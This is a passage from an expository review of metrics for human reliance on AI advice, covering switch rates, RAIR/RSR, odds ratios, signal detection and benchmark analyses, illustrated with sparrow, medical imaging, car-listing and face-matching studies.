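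The bottom row uses the formulas in Raees and Papangelis's appendix. These formulas count only switches to a wrong answer as over-reliance, although the paper's table also calls the 000 pattern over-reliance. They divide by all disagreements, including those where the AI was right and over-reliance was impossible. By this measure, under-reliance looks more common than over-reliance, but mainly because the AI was right in most of the disagreements.

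The middle row best shows how people respond when wrong advice contradicts a correct answer. The traditional count is still useful to a hospital that wants to know how many of its AI's mistakes will reach patients, because it includes the ones doctors would have made anyway. The traditional count is also the only one of the three available in a concurrent design, where researchers can correct for shared mistakes by subtracting the error rate of an unaided group, as in the sparrow study.

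### Two odds ratios

Cabitza and colleagues measure technology dominance with odds ratios instead of shares. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. Their measure of automation bias compares the odds of giving up a right answer for wrong advice with the odds of keeping it, where $N$ is the total number of trials:

$$\text{Automation bias} = \frac{n_{100}}{N - n_{100}} \times \frac{N - n_{101}}{n_{101}} = \frac{6}{94} \times \frac{91}{9} \approx 0.65$$

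Their measure of algorithm aversion does the same for right advice, comparing the odds of rejecting it with the odds of accepting it:

$$\text{Algorithm aversion} = \frac{n_{010}}{N - n_{010}} \times \frac{N - n_{011}}{n_{011}} = \frac{10}{90} \times \frac{85}{15} \approx 0.63$$

Lower values are better for both ratios. Automation bias above 1 means the participant gave up more right answers than she kept, and algorithm aversion above 1 means she rejected more right advice than she accepted. Campagner, Cabitza and colleagues call the second ratio self-anchoring bias.

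Casolin and colleagues argue that these ratios measure the same effects as RSR and RAIR, but they chose RSR and RAIR because those are simpler to calculate and interpret. Automation bias is above 1 exactly when RSR is below 0.5, and algorithm aversion is above 1 exactly when RAIR is below 0.5. The total number of trials also affects the ratios slightly, which is why the two ratios differ in the example even though RAIR and RSR are equal. Campagner and colleagues state that automation bias equals 1 when RSR is 0, but their formula gives 1 when RSR is 0.5 and requires dividing by zero when RSR is 0.

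Campagner and colleagues prefer the odds ratios, partly because the formulas use all $N$ trials and so might give more precise estimates than a score calculated from a few disagreements. This advantage seems doubtful, because the automation bias ratio in the example depends almost entirely on the 6 answers the participant surrendered and the 9 she kept. Another 900 trials in which she and the AI agreed would only move the ratio from 0.65 to 0.66, and would add no information about how she responds to wrong advice.

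### When there are more than two classes

With two classes, a participant and an AI that are both wrong must have given the same answer, but with three or more they can give different wrong answers. Suppose the photograph shows a Nelson's sparrow, the participant answers Savannah, the AI's label is Le Conte's, and she switches to Le Conte's. She has clearly followed the AI, but her pattern is 000, the same as if they had agreed from the start.

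When a participant switches from one wrong answer to different wrong advice from the AI, the trial raises the switch rate but affects neither RAIR nor RSR, since neither of the original answers was right. *Knowing About Knowing* restricts the four patterns of appropriate reliance to disagreements in which either the person or the AI has the right answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* counts following different but wrong advice on a multiple-choice question as over-reliance, even if the person's first answer was also wrong. Both choices are defensible, because the switch didn't make the participant's answer any less correct, but it shows that wrong advice can persuade her. Researchers who use many classes should at least report how many such trials there were, because readers can't identify them from a table that records only whether answers were right or wrong.

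### Pooling everyone's trials or averaging people's scores

To combine participants' answers, researchers can either pool everyone's trials and calculate one RAIR, or calculate a RAIR for each person and take the average. Schemmer and colleagues' formulas add up trials, which Casolin and colleagues interpret as pooling all participants' data. Casolin and colleagues object that pooling gives people who make more mistakes on their own more influence on the result.

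Suppose the 100 trials in the example came from two people. An experienced birdwatcher was wrong when the AI was right on 5 photographs, and switched on 1 of them. A beginner was wrong when the AI was right on 20 photographs, and switched on 14. Their individual scores are 0.20 and 0.70, which average 0.45. Pooling their trials gives 15 out of 25, or 0.60, which is higher because 20 of those 25 trials came from the beginner.

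Casolin and colleagues say that less accurate participants raise the pooled RAIR. That happens in this example only because the beginner was also more willing to switch, and a beginner who was less willing would lower it. Pooling is reasonable for measuring what share of all the useful advice people took, while averaging is better for describing how a typical person behaves. The choice matters most when researchers compare groups, because pooled RAIR could differ just because one group includes more beginners.

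One problem with averaging is that each person's score may come from very few trials. In Casolin and colleagues' study, the AI was right on only seven birds. Participants got about 60% of first answers right, so a typical person would have been wrong on about three of those seven. With three trials, a person's RAIR can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. This probably explains some of the wide spread in RAIR, which had a standard deviation of 37 percentage points among people who saw no explanations.

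RAIR is undefined for some participants. If a participant correctly identifies every bird that the AI does, she makes no mistakes that it could correct, so her RAIR is 0 divided by 0. Casolin and colleagues give such people a score of 50%, on the grounds that this represents neither appropriate nor inappropriate reliance. This keeps everyone in the analysis, but it gives a participant who never needed the AI the same score as one who rejected half of its useful advice. It also pulls the group's average towards 50%, especially when there are few trials or the participants are very accurate. Leaving these people out would also skew the sample, because they tend to be the most accurate participants.

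The chance level for reliance scores depends on the number of possible answers, so it is not always 50%. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, people used a list of symptoms to choose among three diseases, and the researchers set the chance level for both scores at 0.33. Someone who picked each final answer at random would choose the AI's answer a third of the time and their own first answer a third of the time.

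The surest way to avoid undefined scores is to show people more trials and more wrong advice. Participants in that study judged 60 cases with each of two AIs. The models were right about 82% and 73% of the time on test data, but the researchers made half of the advice wrong so that they could calculate both scores meaningfully.

### Measuring the AI's influence

Campagner and colleagues argue that researchers should measure whether an AI changes people's minds, and whether the changes are for the better, because people can agree with an AI at a high rate without being influenced by it. They tested their measures on four earlier studies in which medical professionals gave a first answer, saw an AI's advice and answered again.

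Their influence index is the increase in agreement between the person and the AI after the person sees the advice. Before subtracting, they correct both agreement rates for chance, using a statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha. This statistic is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. In the sparrow example, agreement rises from 60% to 81%. If the participant and the AI each name the two species equally often, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so the corrected figures are about 0.20 and 0.62, and the influence index is 0.42.

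They also report deference strength, which is the number of times people switch to the AI's answer divided by the number of times people receive advice. They equate it with the switch rate, but the switch rate divides only by the number of disagreements. In the example, deference strength is 21% and the switch rate is 52.5%.

| Measure | Endoscopy | X-ray | ECG | MRI | Sparrow example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
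| Agreement rate | 81% | 72% | 79% | 71% | 81% |
| Deference strength | 7% | 19% | 10% | 3% | 21% |
| Influence index | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Automation bias | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| Algorithm aversion | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 6.94 | 0.63 |

The X-ray and MRI studies have almost the same agreement rate, but the AI's influence differed greatly between them. In the MRI study, 12 radiologists looked for knee injuries in 120 scans. Their first answers were right 79% of the time, and the AI was right 80% of the time. Two readers with those accuracies would agree on about 67% of the scans even if their mistakes were unrelated, so an agreement rate of 71% is weak evidence that the radiologists followed the AI. They changed only 6% of their answers, and about half of those changes were towards the AI's answer. When their first answer was wrong, they were far more likely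 to reject right advice than to accept it (an algorithm aversion ratio of 6.94).

The influence index was highest in the X-ray study, where people changed their answers much more often. But that study had only 84 answers, from seven orthopaedists who each judged 12 images, so its figures are much less certain than those from the endoscopy study, which had 274 participants.

A large influence index isn't necessarily good, because switches to wrong answers raise it too. Campagner and colleagues therefore also calculate dominance orientation, which is the number of changes to a right answer minus the number of changes to a wrong one, divided by all changes. In the sparrow example, this is 15 minus 6, divided by 21, or 0.43. It was 0.18 in the MRI study and 0.71 in the ECG study, so a much larger share of the changes were to right answers in the ECG study.

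Another of their measures brings back the trials that began in agreement. They ask people how confident they are before and after the advice. If both the person and the AI are right and the person becomes more confident, they count the AI's confirmation as beneficial. If both are wrong and the person becomes less confident, they count this as beneficial distrust. They add these trials to the ones in which a disagreement ended well, together with the rare 001 pattern, and divide by all trials:

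$$\text{Appropriate reliance} = \frac{n_{011} + n_{101} + n_{001} + n_{111\uparrow} + n_{000\downarrow}}{N}$$

The arrows mark a rise or fall in confidence. If the sparrow participant became more confident on 30 of the 55 photographs that both got right, and less confident on 1 of the 5 that both got wrong, her score would be (15 + 9 + 0 + 30 + 1) / 100, or 0.55.

Some of this could happen by luck, so Campagner and colleagues compare the score with what they would expect if the person's and the AI's decisions were unrelated:

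$$\text{Appropriate influence} = 1 - \frac{1 - \text{appropriate reliance}}{1 - \text{appropriate reliance expected by chance}}$$

The score is 1 for perfectly appropriate reliance, 0 for reliance no better than chance, and negative for anything worse. The ECG study scored 0.04, while the endoscopy, X-ray and MRI studies scored −0.05, −0.22 and −0.59. Taken literally, the negative scores mean that participants in those three studies relied on the AI less appropriately than they would have by chance.

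That conclusion is probably too harsh. When Campagner and colleagues calculate the chance level, they assume that confidence is equally likely to rise or fall and ignore the possibility that it stays the same. But people often give the same rating twice, especially on a short scale. The radiologists in the MRI study rated their confidence from 1 to 6. A radiologist who was right, gave a 6 and then saw the AI agree could not become more confident, so her trial counted against her. This may account for part of the −0.59, although the AI also seems to have had almost no effect on these radiologists when measured by the influence index, which doesn't use confidence ratings.

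## Do the scores show good judgement or only willingness to follow?

If an AI is usually right, people who follow it more often will usually get more answers right, even if they can't tell its good advice from its bad. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work this out for concurrent tasks with two possible answers. If the AI is right with probability $p$ and someone accepts a random share $A$ of its advice, then

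$$\text{Expected accuracy} = A\,p + (1-A)(1-p)$$

The first term covers correct advice that the person accepts, and the second covers wrong advice that they reject. If an AI is right 80% of the time, someone who accepts a random half of its labels will be right 50% of the time, and someone who accepts a random 90% will be right 74% of the time. A change to the interface that only made participants more willing to accept advice could therefore raise accuracy from 50% to 74%, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that they had become better at judging the advice.

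The same thing can happen in a sequential design. The sparrow participant from the 100-trial example disagreed with the AI on 40 photographs. The AI was right on 25 of these and she was right on 15, so even if she tossed a coin each time to decide whether to switch, her switches would, on average, correct more mistakes than they caused.

| What she does when she and the AI disagree | Right answers out of 100 |
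| --- | --- |
| Always keeps her own answer | 70 |
| Switches at random, as often as she really did (52.5%) | about 75 |
| Switches as she really did | 79 |
| Always switches | 80 |
| Switches only when the AI is right | 95 |

A participant went from 70 right answers to 79 after seeing the AI's advice. Someone who switched answers equally often but could not judge the advice would have gained about five, so her judgement accounts for only about four of the nine extra right answers.

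### Hits and false alarms

Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general readiness to say yes. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) cites work from the 1980s that applied it to people using automated aids, treating the person and the machine as two detectors looking for the same signal, such as a tumour on a scan. More recently, some researchers have treated correct advice as the signal. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach and credits it to Langer and colleagues (2024).

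When the person and the AI disagree, switching to correct advice is a hit and switching to wrong advice is a false alarm. The hit rate $H$ is therefore RAIR, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is 1 minus RSR.

The theory assumes that some advice strikes the person as more convincing than other advice, and that she switches when it is convincing enough. In the simplest version, the convincingness of right advice follows a bell curve, and that of wrong advice follows another curve of the same width, usually centred lower. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. The criterion, $c$, is how convincing the advice must be before she switches, measured from the midpoint between the centres:

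$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5)$ is 0. The sparrow participant's RAIR and RSR are both 0.60, so her hit rate is 0.60 and her false-alarm rate is 0.40. Since $z(0.60)$ is about 0.25 and $z(0.40)$ is about −0.25, her $d'$ is about 0.51 and her criterion is 0.

A $d'$ of 0 would mean that she switched to right and wrong advice at the same rate. With a $d'$ of 0.51, she would find right advice more convincing than wrong advice about 64% of the time if she compared one piece of each. A criterion of 0 means that she doesn't lean towards accepting or rejecting advice. It is negative for people who accept advice readily and positive for those who are reluctant to.

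The next table shows what would happen if her criterion changed and her $d'$ stayed the same.

| Criterion | RAIR | RSR | $d'$ | Right answers out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 76.7 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 79.0 |
| −0.5 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 80.4 |
| −1.0 | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 80.8 |

With a criterion of −0.5, she is more accurate than the AI and so achieves complementary performance, but she is no better at judging its advice than when she scored 79. The last row shows about the best score she can get with this $d'$, which is less than one correct answer more than she would get by copying every label.

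As she moves down the table, she would seem to improve if we looked only at RAIR and to get worse if we looked only at RSR. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* combines the two scores in a ratio, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.3 when her criterion moves from 0 to −0.5.

An intervention that only changes how willing people are to follow AI advice reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI that recommended an answer, one that offered analysis and one that played devil's advocate. The devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, and the recommender did the opposite. The analyst reduced both when the AI performed poorly, which suggests that people got better at telling good advice from bad.

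Estimating $d'$ requires a lot of data. The sparrow participant had 25 chances to score a hit and 15 to raise a false alarm, so the margin of error on her $d'$ is about 0.8 either way. Even after 100 photographs, a researcher couldn't rule out that she had no discrimination. In a session of only a dozen photographs, many people would have a hit rate of exactly 0 or 1, for which $z$ is infinite. Researchers can estimate $d'$ much more reliably for a group than for one person.

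### Reluctant people with a good adviser

Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks that included judging skin lesions, deepfake videos and hotel reviews. The AI was right 77% of the time overall. When it disagreed with people, they switched to its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

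These averages correspond to a $d'$ of about 0.43 and a criterion of about 0.63. People resisted four out of five wrong suggestions, but they also resisted most of the right ones, so measuring only over-reliance would make their judgement look better than it was. Per 100 cases, people faced right advice that contradicted them about 21 times and wrong advice that contradicted them about 13 times. At the average rates, they would gain about seven right answers by switching and lose two or three, for a net gain of four or five. Switching every time would have gained 21 and lost 13, for a net gain of eight.

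Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure in which a person and the AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people advice, with a difference of 4.5 percentage points in the pooled data. The tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, and against it in 47% of those where it was wrong.

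Berger and colleagues attribute the difference to people's poor discrimination and their reluctance to take advice. Their averages suggest that reluctance matters more. The tie-breakers' figures give a $d'$ of about 0.48, hardly better than the 0.43 of the people who got advice, but a criterion of −0.31 instead of 0.63. The comparison is rough because averaging over ten different tasks can hide what happened in each.

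The remedy also depends on the task. In the hotel-review data, from an experiment by Lai and Tan (2019), the AI spotted fake reviews with 87% accuracy and unaided people with 51%. Berger and colleagues calculate that these people could have matched or beaten the tie-break procedure just by taking more advice. In a task with book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. The criterion was already close to neutral, so only much better discrimination would have helped.

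### Counting the answers lost

Guo and colleagues separate the same two problems by calculating how much each one lowers performance. They imagine a rational person who chooses between the participant's own answer and the AI's, and compare the participant's score with three other scores.

| Score | Meaning | Sparrow example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rational baseline | The better of always following the AI and never following it | 80 |
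| Rational benchmark | The best choice on every photograph | 95 |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | The best choice for someone who switches exactly as often as the participant | 91 |
| Behavioural performance | The participant's actual score | 79 |

The participant switched 21 times. If all 21 switches had been to correct advice, she would have missed 4 of the 25 mistakes that the AI could correct, and scored 91. The difference between 95 and 91 is her reliance loss, which comes from switching too seldom. The difference between 91 and 79 is her discrimination loss, which comes from switching on the wrong photographs. Guo and colleagues divide both by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which is 15 here, giving a reliance loss of 0.27 and a discrimination loss of 0.80.

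By this analysis, three-quarters of her shortfall comes from poor discrimination. She also under-relies slightly, switching on 52.5% of the disagreements when a perfect chooser would switch on 62.5%. The case-by-case counts, by contrast, all showed some over-reliance.

Only someone who knew which answer was right in every disagreement could reach the benchmark of 95. The rational person in the framework knows only how likely each answer is to be right, given the picture and the two answers. If the pictures contained no clue about which answer was right, her best policy would be to follow the AI every time, and the benchmark would be 80.

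A case in between is probably more realistic. Suppose 20 of the 40 disagreements are about clear photographs, and the participant is right on 12 of them and the AI on 8. The other 20 are about blurry photographs, and she is right on 3 and the AI on 17. A rational person who knew this would keep her own answer on the clear photographs and switch on the blurry ones, scoring 55 + 12 + 17 = 84 while switching half the time. The real participant's switch rate would then be nearly ideal, and she would be 5 answers short of the benchmark instead of 16.

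Researchers rarely know how much information a picture contains, so Guo and colleagues calculate an upper bound for the benchmark by treating every item as unique and a lower bound by grouping similar items. They relied mainly on the upper bound when reanalysing three published experiments, and report that the lower bound supported the same conclusions.

None of the three used pictures, but the results show why the distinction matters. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), people answered questions from a law-school admission test with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely too much on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than they should have, but that this reduced their performance very little. Choosing poorly when to follow it reduced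 their performance far more, so persuading them to follow it less often would hardly have helped.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment. The AI was so much better than people that the benchmark was barely above the baseline. Even a perfectly rational participant could have added little to the AI's answers, so the experiment was a poor test of complementary performance.

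### More following, no better judgement

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found that a more informative display raised accuracy almost entirely by making people more compliant with the AI's advice. The 240 participants, from Germany and Austria, had experience of buying or assessing used cars. Each saw 16 listings with photographs, technical details and an asking price, and judged whether the price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had decided the correct answers beforehand. The advice came from the language model GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was correct for 75% of them.

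One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the technical details alone. A third saw the overall verdict with an explanation, and the last saw all three verdicts, each with an explanation. Mishra and colleagues thought people might suspect a mistake if the separate verdicts conflicted.

In this study, appropriate reliance meant giving the right final answer, so it was identical to accuracy. It rose from 61.8% in the group given the least information to 66.9% in the group given the most.

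| | Overall verdict only | All verdicts with explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right final answers | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |

People who saw more followed right advice more often and rejected wrong advice less often. For every point they gained on right advice, they lost about 0.9 points on wrong advice. This is close to the one-to-one ratio that Mishra and colleagues would expect if people simply agreed with the AI more. Accuracy still rose because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong.

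Participants answered only once per listing, so these rates cover all trials and aren't directly comparable with RAIR and RSR. Applying the same formula to them gives a $d'$ of 0.31 for the first group and 0.38 for the last, a difference well within the margin of error. Each group also gave only 240 answers to wrong advice, and Mishra and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in how the four groups responded to it. A small improvement in discrimination is therefore possible, but greater willingness to follow advice is enough to explain the results.

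On listings where the AI's separate verdicts agreed, showing them to people raised the rate of following right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut the rate of rejecting wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Showing them made almost no difference when they conflicted. Agreement was no evidence that the advice was right, because the researchers had made the AI equally accurate whether its verdicts agreed or not.

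Even the best group was eight points less accurate than the AI. When participants overrode its answer, they were wrong about twice as often as they were right.

### How often does the pair beat the better partner?

Results like this are common. According to Mishra and colleagues, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone. Some pairs may have done better, and the experiments used AI systems from 2024 or earlier.

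The later analysis by Berger and colleagues covers fewer tasks but explains more, because it separates discrimination from willingness to follow advice. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, looked for complementary performance on written questions with a newer model, GPT-5-mini. The model alone was right on 68.9% of the questions. Choosing between its answer and a person's, based on how confident each was, raised accuracy to only 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence was a poor guide to which ones.

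Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's top two answers on questions where it was least confident. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%, so people and the model together technically achieved complementary performance. But most of the improvement came from adopting correct suggestions. People gained 17.4 points on questions where the model was right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

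A pair can also beat the AI by luck. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, an AI is right on 7 of 10 decisions, and a person who accepts 7 of its 10 recommendations at random has an 18% chance of scoring higher than the AI. In the sparrow study by Bogani and colleagues, where the AI was right on 8 of 10 photographs, someone who rejected a single label at random would have a 20% chance of beating it. Averaging over many people removes most of this luck, but one person's score out of ten is weak evidence of whether they can spot mistakes.

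### Is following a better AI appropriate in itself?

One could object that this is unfair to people who follow a good adviser. The sparrow participant considered every disagreement and scored 79, but she would have scored 80 by copying every label. If copying is the best she can do, it seems strange to call it inappropriate.

Raees and Papangelis favour a case-by-case definition, under which each wrong label a participant accepts from the AI counts against her. Guo and colleagues judge her overall policy instead, so if a rational person would always follow the AI, they treat an occasional wrong answer as bad luck.

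Schoeffer and colleagues also define over-reliance at the level of policy, as accepting a larger share of the AI's advice than the share that is right. By this standard, the ideal with an AI that is right 80% of the time is to accept 80% of its labels, but only if those are the correct ones. A person who accepts 80% of the labels at random will be right 68% of the time, less often than if they accepted them all.

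This definition can be misleading, as in one of the experiments they reanalysed, by Liu and colleagues (2021). With one type of explanation, participants accepted 86% of the advice from an AI that was right about 67% of the time, and their own accuracy was 61.5%. They count as over-reliant, but they rejected more correct advice than wrong advice, so a warning to follow the AI less would probably have made them less accurate.

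The policy view therefore seems right about blame, as long as the participant cannot spot a wrong label. But if a reference image shows her that the bird lacks the stripes its label implies and she ignores this, her policy is poor even though the AI is usually right.

Despite this objection, accuracy and RAIR still don't measure judgement. Someone who copies every AI label has a perfect RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and adds nothing to what the AI could do alone. If her job is to catch the AI's mistakes, she isn't doing it, even if copying is a sensible policy.

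Whether copying is the best policy also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In the sparrow example, always switching corrects 25 mistakes and causes 15. If losing a right answer were twice as bad as leaving a mistake uncorrected, the 15 losses would outweigh the 25 gains, and she would do better to ignore the AI. In medicine, for instance, dismissing a cancer the doctor had already spotted could be far worse than ordering an unnecessary test.

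A policy that suits one AI can also fail with another. Suppose a less accurate model replaces the first and produces the case described earlier, where only the AI is right on 10 photographs and only the participant is right on 20. She would lose two right answers with her usual switching, six or seven if she switched as readily as in the last row of the criterion table, and 10 if she copied every label. Better discrimination would help her with either model. With a $d'$ of 1.5 and a neutral criterion, she would gain about 16 right answers from the first AI and about 3 from the second.

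## Does asking for a first answer change what is measured?

A first answer shows whether advice changed a person's mind, but giving one may change how the person treats the advice. Someone who has just answered "Savannah" may stick with it to be consistent. She may also look at the photograph more carefully than she would at work, where the software's label would already be on the screen.

Agreement with AI advice is hard to interpret without a first answer, even in real use. In Catalonia, a program called RisCanvi rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, and an official then confirms or changes the rating. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a report that officials disagree with the program only 3.2% of the time. This could mean that officials rely heavily on the program or that they would have given the same ratings unaided,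 but nobody recorded their unaided ratings.

Anchoring is the pull of early information on later judgments. The anchor can be the AI's label in a concurrent design or the person's own answer in a sequential one. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews swayed people most when they came before the reviews. People who had read the reviews first often didn't revise their opinion.

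People are also less likely to give up answers they are sure of. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 disagreements between an AI and 27 people who had answered first. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58. Someone who would switch half the time at one confidence level would switch about 37% of the time at the next level up. If committing to an answer makes people surer of it, it should also make them harder to persuade, though this analysis doesn't test this.

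### Noisy pictures of everyday objects

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, developed a picture task that works with either design. Participants sort photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, into 16 everyday classes such as chair, dog and truck. The researchers make this difficult by adding phase noise. A photograph can be described as a sum of many wave patterns of light and dark, and phase noise shifts each pattern by a random amount, so edges no longer line up. The 256 photographs have eight levels of noise, from none to shifts of up to 170 degrees in either direction. People classify nearly all the clean photographs correctly, but at the highest noise level they do little better than guessing, which would get one in 16 right.

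The advice comes from a real image classifier, VGG-19. The researchers trained three versions of it on noisy pictures for different lengths of time. Classifier A was trained for a tenth of one pass through the training pictures and is less accurate than people. Classifier B was trained for one pass and is about as accurate as people. Classifier C was trained for ten passes and is more accurate than people. Participants see a grid of the 16 classes, with darker shading for those the classifier rates as more likely.

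Some pictures are difficult for people but not for classifiers, and vice versa, so each can sometimes correct the other. UCI News' *UCI researchers develop hybrid human machine framework for building smarter AI* (2022) describes a picture that people confidently identified as a chair but the algorithm had trouble classifying. In other cases, the algorithm confidently labeled an object that people could hardly make out.

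Tejeda and colleagues ran the task in both designs. In the concurrent experiment, 60 people each classified 192 pictures with the AI's advice on screen and 64 without it. In the sequential experiment, another 75 people classified 192 pictures, answering before and after seeing the advice. Everyone rated their confidence as low, medium or high with each answer, and was told the correct class at the end of each trial. The researchers didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was.

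### Inferring an answer that nobody gave

For the concurrent experiment, the researchers estimated each participant's missing first answer with a statistical model, starting from the trials without AI. The model gives each person $i$ an ability $a_i$ and each picture $j$ a difficulty $d_j$, and calculates the probability $\theta_{ij}$ of a right unaided answer:

$$\log\frac{\theta_{ij}}{1-\theta_{ij}} = s_j\,a_i - d_j$$

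The number $s_j$ is larger for pictures that separate able people from less able ones more sharply. For example, someone with an ability of 1 has a 60% chance of recognising a picture with $s_j = 1$ and $d_j = 0.6$. The researchers can estimate this chance even if she saw that picture only with advice, because other people classified it without advice and she classified other pictures without advice. The model treats the 15 wrong classes as equally likely if she is wrong. It also estimates how confident she would have been, since people tend to be more confident about pictures they are likely to get right.

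The next step brings in the AI. If the participant's hidden answer matches the AI's, she keeps it. If it doesn't, she adopts the AI's answer with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise keeps her own. When the AI is right, her chance of a right final answer is therefore

$$\theta + (1-\theta)\,\alpha$$

The researchers work backwards from this. Suppose that people like her get a picture right 60% of the time unaided and 80% of the time with the right label on screen. The advice has corrected half of the 40% they would have got wrong, so $\alpha$ is 0.5. When the AI is wrong, her chance of giving its wrong answer is

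$$\frac{1-\theta}{15} + \left(1-\frac{1-\theta}{15}\right)\alpha$$

With the same numbers this is about 51%, including just under 3 percentage points from cases where she would have made the same mistake anyway. Bogani and colleagues used similar reasoning in the sparrow study when they subtracted an unaided group's errors, but this model applies it to each person and picture.

Finally, the model lets $\alpha$ vary with confidence. Each combination of the person's confidence (three levels) and the AI's (four levels) has its own value, making 12 for each classifier. Because 192 trials leave only about 16 for each combination, the model pulls each person's values towards the group's average.

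People were most likely to adopt advice when they were unsure and the AI was confident, and they adopted more of it from the more accurate classifiers. The sequential experiment, where the researchers could count switches directly, showed the same pattern, though the rates differed somewhat. This supports both the model and the idea that asking for a first answer didn't greatly change people's behaviour in this task.

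The model depends on some strong assumptions. It assumes that the hidden answer is independent of the advice, but a person who sees "dog" beside a smeared picture may never form an opinion of her own. This would produce a high $\alpha$, just as if she had thought of "bear" and then switched to "dog". The model also assumes that $\alpha$ doesn't depend on whether the advice is right. If the label "bear" helps someone see the bear, the model can separate this from willingness to follow the AI only through the confidence ratings.

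Other researchers have since tried to improve on it. Marques Mourato and Boidot (2026), in *Probabilistic modeling of JAS behavior*, argue that its table of reliance values needs refinement to explain unexpected results. They tested a new model on the same data and on sonar analysts looking for mines with advice from two people and an AI. *Mix and Match* divides people into types of decision-maker, each with its own way of using advice. This could matter because an average $\alpha$ of 0.5 would describe nobody if half the participants copied nearly all the advice and half ignored nearly all of it.

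### How close were people to the best policy?

Tejeda and colleagues also calculated which values of $\alpha$ would have produced the most correct answers, given people's unaided accuracy and confidence. They found that for each combination of confidence levels, a person should either always take the advice or never take it. In many of these situations, participants switched only some of the time, so they did not follow the best policy exactly.

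Their accuracy was still in or near the top 10% of what all possible policies would achieve. This standard is easier to meet than it sounds, because the researchers generated the competing policies by drawing each $\alpha$ at random. Many of these policies would make no sense, such as taking advice mostly when the person is sure and the AI is not. Anyone with a rough idea of when to ask for help should beat most of them. The ranking shows that people's reliance was sensible, but it is weaker evidence that they could hardly have done better.

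*An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022) compared 132 people in the concurrent design with a stricter benchmark. The benchmark counts a picture as right if either the person or the AI would have got it right, which is the score of someone who always knows whom to believe. The paper reports that participants came close to this upper bound with all three classifiers and showed no automation bias.

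Tejeda Lemus and colleagues tested for automation bias by checking whether people were as accurate as the AI, since anyone who always copies its answers will match its accuracy. Participants were more accurate than classifier A and close to classifiers B and C, though the researchers point to subtle differences as evidence that people weren't simply copying.

This rules out complete copying but not a strong bias. Suppose an AI is right on 60 of 100 pictures, and a participant accepts all 60 right labels and 30 of the 40 wrong ones. If she gets the other 10 right, she scores 70 and beats the AI despite accepting three-quarters of its mistakes. The results for B and C are also less impressive than they appear. If people were close to both the classifier and the upper bound, those two scores can't have been far apart, so someone who copied every label would also have come fairly close to the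 upper bound.

Still, people improved with classifier A even though its advice was worse on average than their own answers, which is hard to explain unless they judged well when to follow it. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest they could do this because they are experts at recognising everyday objects and know when they are unsure, because rating their confidence made them reflect, and because feedback taught them how good the AI was. A novice identifying sparrows without feedback has only the confidence rating to help her.

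### Holding back advice in face matching

In three experiments, Kokje and colleagues asked people in Germany to judge whether two photographs showed the same man, and varied when the advice came. The advice came from a real face-recognition model that was right on 92.5% of the pairs. Participants knew that it could be wrong but not how often.

In one experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict automatically on half of 160 pairs and had to press a key to see it on the rest. They pressed the key on only 27% of those pairs. Overall accuracy was about the same either way. People followed the verdict more when they had asked for it, probably because they asked when they were unsure. They also made more mistakes on pairs where they hadn't asked and the AI was right, which cancelled out the benefit.

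In another experiment, 77 people always saw the verdict, but for half the pairs they saw a rating of how similar the two faces were only if they asked for it. They asked on about 13% of those pairs, and on these they followed the verdict less often than usual. Kokje and colleagues think people wanted the rating when they already doubted the verdict. In both experiments, people chose which trials came with the extra information, so their behaviour on those trials may not show how they would respond to it in general.

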